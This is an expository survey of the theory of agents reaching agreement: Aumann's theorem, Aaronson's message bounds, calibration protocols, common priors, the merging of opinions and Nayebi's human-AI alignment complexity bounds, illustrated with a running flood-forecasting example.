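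During training, each of these agents learns to produce messages that are similar to its partner's at the same moment and different from its partner's at other moments. When acting, each agent compares its own recent messages with its partner's and uses whichever set better explains what it has observed. The agents don't use the naming game's acceptance rule.

When both agents could see everything, communication made almost no difference. As their view got worse, agents that had learned with messages increasingly outperformed agents that had learned alone, though they did not do as well as a pair whose models were directly connected. Switching off the messages after training clearly hurt performance only when each agent was completely blind to one direction. The messages also traced the point's true path more accurately than those of the connected pair, perhaps because agents without access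 to each other's models have to put more information in their messages. But the agents learned by copying expert demonstrations of a single curve, so we don't know whether they could plan something new.

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a related approach in which agents build a common map of a space by learning to predict what their partners will observe.

### What the parents lose

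Matsui and colleagues directly measured what each agent loses. They had two captioning networks play a version of the naming game that used whole captions instead of labels. One network had learned from COCO, whose captions plainly describe what is in each photo, and the other from CC3M, whose looser captions come from the web. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote. The last column is for agents that accepted every caption their partner proposed.

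| Agent | Test photos | Before | With the acceptance rule | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | its own | 31.61 | 20.77 | 9.59 |
| CC3M | its own | 7.42 | 3.50 | 1.64 |
| COCO | its partner's | 1.30 | 2.30 | 4.19 |
| CC3M | its partner's | 6.32 | 17.50 | 26.52 |

Agents that accepted everything each became nearly what the other had been. The acceptance rule roughly halved the damage, but both agents still lost a third or more of their score on their own photos, even though they kept practising on old examples to avoid forgetting. Much of this loss may be a change of style, because on a measure of how well captions fit the photos regardless of wording, the COCO agent fell only from 0.808 to 0.788 and the CC3M agent rose slightly. The COCO agent also gained concepts. Before the game it described a drawing of a bee as a white bird, and afterwards it used "honeybee", a word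 its own training data didn't contain.

In the experiment where weight averaging scored 0.010, the captioning game raised the two networks to 0.404 and 0.394. Running both original networks together scored 0.368 and took almost twice as long, while a network trained on all the object types scored 0.480. So the game can produce a better captioner than either original network, but it replaces both of them. That may be worthwhile for captions, but not for Ana if her warning thresholds depend on her old probabilities.

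She can check a proposed merger by running the old and new networks on her own records and comparing their probabilities night by night, paying extra attention to rare floods because they hardly affect an average. If the merger fails, she and Ben can keep their weights unchanged and combine only their outputs. As long as they agree on the probability of a flood, the product rule gives a joint model that extends both, but they have to keep running two networks.

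## What do agents gain by exchanging predictions instead of models?

Ana and Ben can use the product rule only if they give a flood the same probability. If Ana says 33% and Ben says 50%, they could resolve the difference by sharing all their data, but that is often impractical. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who notices a patient's mood or smell and works with a predictive model trained on an enormous number of records. Neither can use the other's data directly. In other cases, the law forbids sharing the data or there is too much to send. The two parties can still exchange forecasts and revise them, and the only concept they need to share is the event they are forecasting.

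### Why agents with a common prior can't agree to disagree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem about where such exchanges must end. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) explains it with information partitions. Ana and Ben have the same prior over a finite set of possible states of the world. Each agent's data divide these states into cells. Ana can tell which of her cells contains the true state, but she can't tell apart the states within it. She knows a fact if it is true in every state of that cell. A fact is common knowledge if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

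*If two agents have a common prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.*

The proof is short.

1. Let C be the set of states in which it is common knowledge that Ana's probability is *a* and Ben's is *b*. Whenever the true state is in C, Ana knows that it is, so the rest of her cell must be in C too. C therefore consists of whole cells of Ana's and, for the same reason, of whole cells of Ben's.
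2. In each of Ana's cells within C, the event has probability *a*. The probability of the event given C is a weighted average of these, so it is also *a*.
3. The same argument with Ben's cells shows that it is *b*. So *a* = *b*.

Common knowledge requires much more than each agent knowing the other's probability. Suppose there are nine equally likely kinds of night, numbered 1 to 9, and the road floods on kinds 3 and 4. Ana's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Tonight is kind 1, so Ana's probability of a flood is 1/3 and Ben's is 1/2.

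Each can work out the other's prediction before anyone speaks. Ana knows that tonight is of kind 1, 2 or 3, so Ben must have narrowed it to {1, 2, 3, 4}. Ben knows that Ana has narrowed it to {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and she would predict 1/3 in either case. They can still disagree because Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his prediction. As far as he knows, tonight could be of kind 4, and then Ana would think he might have narrowed it to {5, 6, 7, 8}.

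Now let them take turns announcing their probabilities.

| Speaker | Announcement | Kinds of night it rules out | Kinds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, when she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 5 and 6, when he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ana | 1/3 | 4, when she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ben changes his mind when Ana repeats her prediction of 1/3, because if tonight had been of kind 4, she would have learned that from his announcement and raised her prediction to 1.

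In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found examples of such dialogues in which the two agents repeat their conflicting numbers at every step until the last, when they suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they recall their proof that such a dialogue always ends in agreement. With finitely many states, announcements can rule states out only finitely many times. Once the announcements rule out no more states, the two numbers are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they must be equal.

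Ben could interpret Ana's 1/3 only because he knew what she would have said on every other kind of night. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson defends the seemingly unrealistic assumption that each agent knows the other's partition, arguing that a full description of a state includes what each agent knows in it. He adds that a common prior would even cover ambiguous words, since both agents would start with the same probability for each reading. These agents can cope with two meanings of "flood" only because they start with something close to a complete joint model, so Aumann's theorem doesn't help agents who have yet to build one.

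### How many messages it takes

Aaronson proved in 2005 that if two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their probabilities, they will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states. For example, the agents need at most 1,000 messages to come within 0.1 with 90% probability, and at most 64 to come within 1/4 with 75% probability.

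The proof follows the average square of the latest announcement, taken over all the states. When Ben answers Ana, he uses both her number and his own data. In the example, Ana says 1/3 on six kinds of night, and Ben then says 1/2 on four of them and 0 on two, which averages 1/3. Because his answers always average out to her number in this way,

average of (Ben's number)² − average of (Ana's number)² = average of (Ben's number − Ana's number)².

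The same holds when Ana answers Ben. In the example, the average square rises from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27 and then stays there. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so the agents can exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages while they still differ by that much.

The agents don't have to send exact probabilities, which can have endless digits. Both can work out what probability a listener would assign if it shared their prior and heard every message but had no data of its own. Each agent then says only whether its own probability is clearly higher than the listener's, clearly lower, or about the same. Each message takes two bits, and the number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a larger constant. The result also extends to groups that pass messages along a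 network.

Real conversations rarely go like this. Suppose Ben gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Ana tells him her estimate is 90%. By the averaging rule, Ana should expect Ben's next estimate to be 90% on average, not slightly above 5%. Aaronson uses this example to show how far people are from ideal agents with a common prior. The guaranteed 1 − δ probability of agreement is also calculated under that prior, so agents may fail to agree much more often if their shared prior is badly wrong about the world.

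### What it costs to compute the messages

Aaronson's bound limits the number of messages but not the computation needed to produce them. If Ben's data consist of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, Ana may have to consider 2^1000 possibilities to interpret one number he sends.

Aaronson therefore designed a procedure for agents with limited computing power. Each agent draws random samples of what the other might have seen. For each sample, it draws further samples of what the other agent would then think the first had seen, and so on, with one layer for each message. The agents also add a little random noise to their announcements. The noise keeps Ana's choice of message from depending on the exact value of her probability, which sampling can't give her, so nobody reading the transcript could reliably distinguish the agents from ideal ones.

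The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is extremely large. Even for ε = δ = 1/2, a very weak standard of agreement, the procedure needs more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits, while ideal agents need at most eight messages. Aaronson called the procedure impractical and expected that others could improve it considerably. His result makes it unlikely that the length of the conversation keeps people from agreeing, but the amount of computation required remains a serious obstacle.

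### Agreement without using all the information

Two agents can agree on a prediction without using most of what they know. The earlier alarm, for example, sounds when exactly one of two sensors is wet (the exclusive-or of their readings). Ana reads one sensor and Ben the other, and each sensor is wet half the time, independently of the other. Whatever they see, Ana and Ben each give the alarm a 50% chance of sounding. Their predictions agree immediately, so exchanging them reveals nothing about the readings, even though the two readings together would tell them for certain whether the alarm sounds.

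Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis pointed out that such cases are rare in the sense that, with probability 1, their agents reach in one step the answer that pooled data would give. For example, if the sensors are wet 51% of the time instead of 50%, Ana says 49% when hers is wet and 51% when it is dry, so Ben can infer her sensor's reading from her forecast. This works only because the forecasts are exact. If the agents round to the nearest ten percent, or treat any gap under five points as agreement, they are stuck at 50% again.

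Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a condition under which near-agreement is enough. Two agents' data are substitutes if each agent's data are worth less to someone who already has the other's. Measured by average squared error, this means

error with Ben's data − error with both ≤ error with neither − error with Ana's data.

The left side is what Ana's data add for someone who has Ben's, and the right side is what they add for someone who has no data. In the alarm example the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails. If Ana and Ben had identical data, the left side would always be 0 and the condition would hold. Frongillo and colleagues use the term "rectangle substitutes" for the requirement that the condition hold at every stage of every possible conversation, when outsiders have already narrowed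 down what each agent might have seen.

Under the substitutes condition, agents who nearly agree are close to the forecast that pooling all their data would give. The proof divides the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the two forecasts are nearly always close, they usually fall in the same interval, so telling Ben which interval Ana's forecast is in would hardly change his forecast. Once an outsider knows the interval, the rest of Ana's data can move the outsider's forecast only slightly, because Ana's forecast lies within that interval. By the condition, the rest of her data would improve Ben's forecast no more than the outsider's, so Ben has little left to learn from her.

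The guarantee is loose. If a quarter of the average squared gap between the agents' forecasts is at most ε, then each agent's average squared distance from the pooled forecast is at most 10ε^(1/3). The agents' forecasts would have to agree to within about a hundredth of a percentage point to guarantee that they are typically within ten points of the pooled forecast. In real conversations, they may be much closer to it than this worst-case bound guarantees.

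The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the nine-night example, Ana's data reduce the error by 2/81 for someone with no other data and by 3/81 for someone with Ben's data. This violates the condition, yet the dialogue still reaches the pooled forecast on every kind of night.

Squared error is a poor measure of agreement about rare disasters. If Ana gives a dam failure one chance in ten billion and Ben gives it one in a hundred, their squared difference is tiny, but they would prepare very differently. Frongillo and colleagues extend both Aaronson's result and their own to other measures, including KL divergence, under which this disagreement is large.

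### Replacing the common prior with a track record

Outside theory, few agents have a common prior or could compute with it. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) instead requires each agent to be right on average in a way anyone can check from the record. Each day, the agents forecast a new outcome, converse until their forecasts are within ε of each other, and then see what happened.

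A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it floods on 30% of the nights when the forecast was 30%. Conversation calibration requires this to hold in every round, for each prediction the other agent might have made in the round before. For example, it must flood on 30% of the nights when Ben said 50% in one round and Ana answered 30% in the next. Ana has to be calibrated only given the last two numbers, rather than the whole conversation so far as an ideal Bayesian would be, so she can learn to do it from a manageable amount of data.

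If both agents meet this condition over a long enough run of days, then on a fraction 1 − δ of the days they agree within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, and the reason is similar. On the nights when Ben said 50% and Ana answered 30%, it flooded 30% of the time, so her average squared error was lower than his by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. Every disagreement larger than ε lowers the error by more than ε², and the error can't fall below zero, which limits the number of rounds. Longer conversations therefore also produce more accurate forecasts.

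Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that turns any predictive model into a partner that approximately satisfies the condition, whoever it talks to. Ideal Bayesians with a correct prior also satisfy it, so Collina and colleagues' result includes Aaronson's as a special case. The agents can also exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, so a doctor doesn't have to state a probability for every possible outcome.

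This removes the need for a joint model at the start. Ben no longer has to know what Ana might have seen, because he can learn from experience how to interpret her 30%. But the agents need many similar occasions and must see the outcome each time, so the method wouldn't help them decide whether to build a new dam.

### What the pair can match

Calibration guarantees agreement and some improvement, but it doesn't prevent the failure in the alarm example, because two agents who always say 50% can be perfectly calibrated. In 2025, Collina and colleagues strengthened the condition so that it guarantees a definite standard of accuracy.

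Ana has a class of rules that turn her data into a forecast, such as all weighted sums of her measurements with weights up to some limit. Ben has a similar class for his data. A joint class contains rules that use both sets of data, but neither agent can run these rules alone, so this class is only a standard of comparison.

Ana has swap regret if, on the nights when she gave a particular forecast in a particular round, some rule in her class would have had a smaller squared error. If that forecast was 30%, for example, she would have done better to swap each 30% for the rule's forecast. *She has no conversation swap regret if no rule in her class would have done better on any such group of nights, even after the groups are divided further by what Ben said just before.* Her class includes constant forecasts, so this condition implies conversation calibration.

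The other requirement is that the classes satisfy the weak-learning condition. *On any collection of nights where some joint rule beats the best constant forecast, some rule in Ana's class or in Ben's class must beat it too*, though the improvement can be much smaller. Weighted sums satisfy this condition because if a weighted sum of all the data helps to predict floods, then Ana's part or Ben's part must help a little by itself.

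The argument that joins these conditions resembles boosting, a method in machine learning that builds an accurate predictor from many weak ones.

1. Every substantial disagreement lowers the error, so in a long enough conversation there must be a round where the agents nearly agree on most nights. The forecasts in that round have almost no swap regret for either agent.
2. Suppose some joint rule were still clearly more accurate. Then there would be some number, say 30%, such that the joint rule did better on the nights when the forecast was 30%.
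3. On those nights 30% must be about the best constant forecast, since the agents would otherwise regret not using a better one. So the joint rule beats the best constant.
4. By the weak-learning condition, a rule in Ana's or Ben's own class also beats it. But then that agent has swap regret, which contradicts step 1.

Over a long run, the pair's average squared error is therefore almost as low as that of the best single rule in the joint class, chosen with hindsight. When the rules are weighted sums, Ana and Ben predict about as well as someone who fitted one weighted sum to their combined data. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the nights, and the agents can achieve it with efficient algorithms.

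The alarm example is consistent with the guarantee, because the best weighted sum of the two readings is a constant 50%, which Ana and Ben match without learning anything from each other. If we add the rule "exactly one sensor is wet" to the joint class, the weak-learning condition fails, since neither reading helps by itself. Collina and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, some forecasts leave neither agent with swap regret but are still worse than a joint rule.

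The result also applies to ideal Bayesians with a common prior. Whatever that prior is, agents who converse long enough will on average be about as accurate as the best weighted sum of their data. Frongillo and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, the full pooled forecast, but only for priors that satisfy the substitutes condition.

### Why the conversation has to go back and forth

Sending Ben one forecast and leaving the rest to him would be simpler for Ana, but it can fail even for weighted sums. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) gives an example. In a river version of it, Ben's gauge is off by an amount that changes every night, and Ana records only the correction, which is the amount to add to Ben's reading to get the true level. The correction and the true level are independent and have the same variance, and we measure each quantity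 from its average.

Ana learns nothing about the level from her correction alone, so her forecast is always the average, and Ben learns nothing from it. His best forecast is half his reading, which leaves half of the original squared error. But if he sends that forecast back, Ana can double it to recover his reading, add her correction, and get the level exactly. Three messages are enough even though the two agents' data are far from being substitutes, since Ana's data are useful only with Ben's.

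Kearns and colleagues study networks in which each agent trains a linear model once, using its own measurements and the forecasts that earlier agents pass to it. The error never rises along a path, so a long path must contain a stretch where it hardly falls. The forecasts along that stretch are nearly identical. Each one makes the best linear use of its agent's own measurements, so their common forecast is nearly the best linear forecast from all of those agents' measurements together. If every *M* agents in a row together see all the variables, then after *D* agents the forecast's error is within order *M*/√*D* of the error of the best linear forecast from all the variables.

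Adding more agents in parallel can't make up for a chain that is too short. For any depth *D*, Kearns and colleagues construct a case where a weighted sum of all the variables predicts perfectly, but no network of depth *D* whose agents each see one variable gets its squared error below 1/(*D* + 1). A manager who hears once from a hundred specialists can therefore do much worse than the last member of a long chain. These are worst cases, and in experiments on two real datasets the forecasts quickly approached the best ones.

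*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, September 2026) shows that agents can combine their information much better when each receives two forecasts instead of one. Each agent sees one of *d* variables. If each hears from only one other agent and there are at least three variables, no finite chain is guaranteed to match the best weighted sum of the variables exactly. If each hears from two others, a suitable network always matches it, even if its designer knew nothing about the data. The network needs a depth of order *d* log *d* and about *d*² agents, up to a constant factor. That constant is very large with two incoming forecasts per agent, so the design is mainly of theoretical interest. With three, a designer who knows how the data are distributed needs a depth of only *d*.

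### Choosing better messages

In the alarm example, Ana could have solved the problem by saying "wet". Forecasts are natural messages for agents to exchange, but they sometimes leave out information the other agent needs.

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, look for good messages of any kind. Two agents see different parts of a situation and exchange messages. A third agent, who hears the messages, then chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward. Trying every scheme to find the one that achieves a given reward with the fewest bits is infeasible, because even a one-bit message can divide an agent's possible observations in exponentially many ways. Bedaywi and colleagues instead sort each agent's observations into a small number of groups, chosen so that replacing observations by their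 groups hardly changes the outcome of any short conversation. This makes it easy to search for a good scheme. The scheme they find can use exponentially more bits than the minimum, but the number doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, so if the minimum is a few bits, the conversation is still short. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid an exponential increase in general when decisions must be perfect.

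By comparison, agents that only seek agreement can do badly. Bedaywi and colleagues construct games where the agents agree on the best action immediately but earn a reward of at most 2^(−*c*/2), where *c* is the number of bits that the best scheme needs and 1 is the highest possible reward. For *c* = 10, that is about 0.03. The agents could keep talking until nothing more they said would change their agreed action, but this may take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. If there were a million possible observations, an agent could instead send its own in 20 bits.

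This approach covers more situations than agreement does, because short, useful message schemes exist whenever the weak-learning condition holds and in other cases too. But whoever designs the messages must know how the two agents' observations vary together and what reward each action would bring, so Ana and Ben would need much of a joint model before they could use this approach.

An outsider can sometimes combine forecasts with less knowledge than that. In an example adapted from Tang and Zhang's *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026), nights come in three equally common kinds. Ana forecasts a 30% chance of a flood on kinds 1 and 2 and 70% on kind 3. Ben forecasts 10% on kind 1 and 60% on kinds 2 and 3. Both are calibrated, so the chance must be 10% on kind 1, where Ben alone says 10%, and 70% on kind 3, where Ana alone says 70%. The chances on kinds 1 and 2 must average 30%, so the chance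 on kind 2 is 50%. Averaging the two forecasts would have given 20%, 45% and 65%, which are all wrong.

The outsider's forecasts extend both agents' forecasts in the sense used so far, because they average 30% on the nights when Ana says 30% and 60% on the nights when Ben says 60%. Usually the equations don't determine every probability. Tang and Zhang show that a computer can still efficiently find a combined forecaster that no other forecaster with the same information could improve on, as long as the combined forecaster may sometimes choose at random between forecasts. If it must always give the same forecast on the same kind of night, even deciding whether improvement is possible is NP-hard.

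### The next question

Suppose that after a year of conversations Ana and Ben give accurate and nearly identical forecasts of floods. They have done this without changing their ontologies or revealing their records, but they agree only about floods. Even if they also agreed on the chance that the bridge will close, they could still disagree on the chance of a flood and a closure together. They would need a separate conversation for that combination and for each of the others that matter to them. Ana would also need the concept of a closure before they could discuss closures, and exchanging flood forecasts will never give her that concept.

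Ana and Ben would also be unprepared for a change in how the river works. If the sluice keeper retires and the replacement closes the gate on different nights, their learned forecasts may become inaccurate at the same time. The calibration methods would correct them only after enough nights of observations. With a joint causal model, Ana and Ben could have worked out the effect before the new keeper's first night.

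## What happens when agents start from different priors?

The rule for updating doesn't determine which prior an agent starts with. Because Ana and Ben started from different priors, the same run of wet winters moved their forecasts in opposite directions. Repeatedly announcing those forecasts to each other wouldn't change them, because Ana and Ben have the same data.

### Should rational agents share a prior?

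John Harsanyi brought the common prior into game theory in 1967, in his work on games where players have different information. Robert Aumann later defended it as a principle of rationality. He argued that people with different information may reasonably assign different probabilities, but people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for doing so. Economists also find the assumption useful. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman reports a common worry that a theorist who can choose each player's prior freely can explain virtually any outcome.

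In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory of choice, which economists generally accept, derives both separately for each person. Morris also argues that the assumption must miss something important about the world, because apparently rational people often disagree in public, which a common prior would make impossible. This is a good objection to the common prior as a description of people, but a weaker one to Aumann's principle, since public disagreement may come from bad reasoning or doubts about each other's honesty.

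We couldn't tell whether Ana and Ben have a common prior by asking each of them what they believe, what they believe the other believes, and so on to any fixed depth. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that if there are finitely many states and the agents' priors give positive probability to the same ones, some model with a common prior would produce all the same answers.

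Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, represents each agent's beliefs about where priors came from with a "pre-prior", which also covers the priors that agents might have had. If an agent's prior and pre-prior are consistent, the agent must believe that its own prior would have been different only if the chances of the relevant events had been different. It must also believe that variations in other agents' priors are otherwise unrelated to those chances.

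Suppose engineers train two copies of Ben from different random starting weights. One copy comes to expect a lasting shift in the climate, and the other expects alternating wet and dry spells. To keep its prior, each copy would have to believe that its own starting weights reflected the climate and the other copy's didn't. If both accept that a random number generator picked the weights, neither can believe this. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

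*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* finds Hanson's argument interesting but not clearly right. One difficulty is that the argument shows that the two copies can't keep both their priors and their beliefs about the random weights, but not which prior they should share. Unlike the copies, Ana and Ben can also keep different priors without this conflict, because Ana can honestly believe that years of training in hydrology made her prior more reliable than Ben's. Their dispute is then about where their priors came from, and they may be able to investigate it by comparing how well hydrologists and traffic systems have predicted floods.

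### When shared data are enough

Ana and Ben may not need to settle any of this if they can watch the same river for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that if two agents give probability zero to the same events, their probabilities for everything they might observe in future become arbitrarily close as they accumulate shared data. Each agent is certain in advance that this will happen.

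For example, suppose both agents think that rain falls on each winter night with some fixed but unknown chance. Ana treats all chances as equally likely at first, so she gives the first night a 50% chance of rain. Ben starts with the beliefs Ana would have after seeing eight nights, one of them wet, so he gives it 20%. After 100 nights, 80 of them wet, Ana's forecast for the next night is 79% and Ben's is 75%. After 1,000 nights, 800 of them wet, their forecasts are 79.9% and 79.4%.

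Agents with different ontologies can easily fail Blackwell and Dubins's condition. If Ana's model assumes that all floods come from the river, she gives probability zero to a flood while the river is low. Ben has seen blocked drains, so he gives it a positive probability. If a drain then floods the road while the river is low, Ana's update rule is undefined, because she has ruled out every possibility that fits the data.

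The condition can also fail when neither agent ever observes anything it thought impossible. Ana has the concept of soil moisture, so she expects a flood to leave the ground wet and make another more likely. She puts the chance of a flood at 60% on the night after one and 10% on any other night. Ben has no concept of anything that carries over from one night to the next, so he treats the nights as independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of a flood. If Ana is right, it will flood on 20% of nights in the long run, and Ben will learn that figure. But even then, after each flood she will put the chance of another the next night at 60% and he will put it at about 20%, however many more nights they watch.

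The failure concerns the infinite record, and it is easy to miss because both models give a positive probability to every finite record of floods. Ana is certain that in the long run floods will be more common after floods than after dry nights, and Ben is certain that they won't be.

Ben could fix this by giving Ana's model a starting probability of 1%. If her model is right, a typical record will raise that to 99% in about 90 nights. But to state her model, he first needs a variable that carries over from one night to the next. Reserving 1% for "something else" isn't enough, because a possibility that makes no predictions can't gain support from the data.

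Even when opinions merge, they merge only about what both agents observe, so the agents may still disagree about, for example, whether the earth moves. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also gives no bound on how long merging takes.

### How far apart can the agents remain?

Hellman gives a limit on disagreement that applies before the agents' opinions have merged. The limit depends on the priors that would fit their current beliefs, which may be closer together than the priors they started from.

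In his example, put here in terms of the river, there are eight kinds of night. Ana's prior gives 1/9 to each of the first six and 1/6 to each of the last two. Ben's gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. From her data, Ana learns whether tonight is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}. Ben learns from his whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Whichever set an agent learns, it then considers every kind of night in that set equally likely. Each agent would therefore have the beliefs it has now if both had started by giving 1/8 to every kind, so Aumann's theorem applies to them even though their actual priors were different.

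To find the prior distance between Ana and Ben, we collect all the priors that would give Ana her current beliefs in each of her cells, and do the same for Ben. We then choose one prior from each collection so that the two are as close as possible. The prior distance, δ, is the largest difference between these two priors in the probability of any event. In the example, δ is zero.

*If two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the probabilities differ by at most the prior distance δ.* If it is common knowledge that Ana gives a flood 33% and Ben gives it 50%, then, as in Aumann's proof, any prior that fits Ana's beliefs must give a flood 33% overall, and any prior that fits Ben's must give it 50%. The closest pair of priors therefore differs by 17 percentage points on a flood, so δ is at least 0.17.

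The distance also limits betting. If neither agent can win or lose more than €1, it can't be common knowledge that each expects to gain more than δ euros. If δ is one millionth, the stakes must exceed a million euros before it can be common knowledge that each expects to gain more than €1. Hellman takes results like this as a reply to the worry that anything can happen without a common prior.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, show that how often agents' current beliefs fit a common prior depends on how the agents' cells overlap. Suppose there are four kinds of night. Ana's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. Whatever odds they give within their cells, we can build a common prior by working along the chain, using Ana's odds for 1 against 2, Ben's for 2 against 3, and Ana's for 3 against 4. If Ben's cells are instead {1, 4} and {2, 3},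 the chain closes into a loop, and his odds for 4 against 1 will usually contradict the other three, which is the same trouble that loops caused for the keepers of the three sluice gates. Hellman and Samet call the first arrangement of cells "tight" and prove that agents with tight cells always have a common prior that fits their beliefs, while agents whose cells aren't tight almost never do.

More data can reduce the prior distance but never increase it, because smaller cells place fewer restrictions on the priors that fit. Hellman proves that the agents must have a common prior once new data has split the cells enough times, and he gives an upper limit on the number of splits needed.

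### What agreement costs without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses Hellman's result to extend Aaronson's bound to agents with different priors. Its framework has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on which of D possible states the world is in, such as how harmless an AI system's answer is or, for Ana and Ben, whether the bridge will close. For every task, each pair of agents' estimates must come within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure.

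For each task, the agents proceed as follows:

1. They announce their expectations in turn, and each announcement may help the others narrow down the state.
2. After each round, they check whether their beliefs now fit a common prior.
3. Once their beliefs do, they adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's protocol.

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the communication needed to reach a common prior, and the second is the communication the agents then need to agree. The high powers come from dividing the permitted chance of failure among all the tasks and pairs of agents, and from assuming that messages have to travel round a ring. For two agents and one task, the bound is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²), even if the agents say only "high", "medium" or "low".

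The number of states, D, usually dominates the bound. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the river, D is 2³⁰, or more than a billion, while the second term is only 10,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. Each extra fact doubles D, so a bound that is linear in D is exponential in the length of the task's description.

The argument for the first term also seems to need another condition. Hellman's theorem allows the new data to come from anywhere, but a message can only pass on what some agent already knows. Suppose Ana and Ben have no private data, and Ana thinks a flood has a 90% chance while Ben thinks it has a 10% chance. Their announcements rule out no states, so they will never reach a common prior or agree. The bound could hold if, for instance, the agents' combined data determined the state. But then Ana and Ben could send each other their data, which would take at most 30 bits each. Exchanging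 a billion forecasts would make sense only if they couldn't share their data directly.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds on the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case. In these results, the distance ν between the agents' priors is at most 1.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
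| Those that first establish a common prior by a particular method, with each bit changing the odds by a limited factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The first bound doesn't contain D. For two agents and one task, it is roughly the number of bits needed to state a number to the required precision, which is about 7 bits for a precision of 1%. Nayebi concludes from this bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That follows if there are exponentially many values, for example a separate one for every state of the world. With a thousand values, the bound would require only some thousands of bits for each pair of agents. The second bound is barely higher than the first, since ν can't exceed 1.

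The third bound does grow with D, but it assumes that the agents' cells are tight. Hellman and Samet's theorem implies that when the cells are tight, some common prior fits the agents' beliefs from the start. The bound therefore describes how much one way of establishing a common prior requires, and other ways of reaching agreement may require less.

### Agents with limited computing power

Nayebi then considers agents that can't calculate exact expectations. They can only evaluate a task's outcome in a given state and draw samples from one another's priors. People may take longer than AI systems to do either. The agents exchange noisy messages and estimate one another's expectations with a version of Aaronson's sampling procedure. This takes time exponential in D, so it is doubly exponential in the number of facts that describe the task.

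Sharing a prior removes the dependence on D, but the procedure is still far from practical. For two agents with a common prior and very loose standards, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of evaluations and samples has about 19 trillion digits. The bound applies to one procedure, and a better one might need far fewer.

A separate result gives a minimum for all procedures that sample this way. If the priors differ by ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples before the first message. For example, if they disagree only about a dam failure that happens on one night in 1,000, an agent has to sample about 1,000 nights to see one. Nayebi gets a minimum that is exponential in D by making ν as small as e^(−D). With only 100 states, the priors then differ by less than one part in 10⁴³, and few plans could depend on such a small difference.

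The dam is a more realistic worry. Random sampling is a poor way to find disagreements about rare disasters, and Nayebi recommends concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. Ana and Ben could compare their forecasts only for nights when the dam is under strain.

Ana and Ben can also avoid the exponential growth if their priors have a simple structure. An earlier version of Nayebi's paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), discusses small state spaces and beliefs with low treewidth, meaning roughly that the graph of dependencies between variables is close to a tree. If the 30 facts form a chain, a prior takes only 59 numbers, one for the first fact and two for each later one. If Ana and Ben agree on the chain, they can compare these numbers one at a time, and if they disagree only about the first fact, they have only one number to discuss.

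### Averaging the agents' opinions

Ana and Ben may have to act before they have resolved their disagreement. They could then pool their opinions, which means calculating one set of probabilities from both of theirs. The simplest method is linear pooling, or taking an average. Suppose they give these probabilities for tonight:

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
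| Flood, if there is a storm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Storm and flood | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

If the agents pool their models before the storm arrives, the pooled model then gives a 0.37/0.5 = 74% probability of a flood. If they wait for the storm, update separately and then average their forecasts, they get 50%. It is odd that the order matters, since the opinions and the news are the same in both cases.

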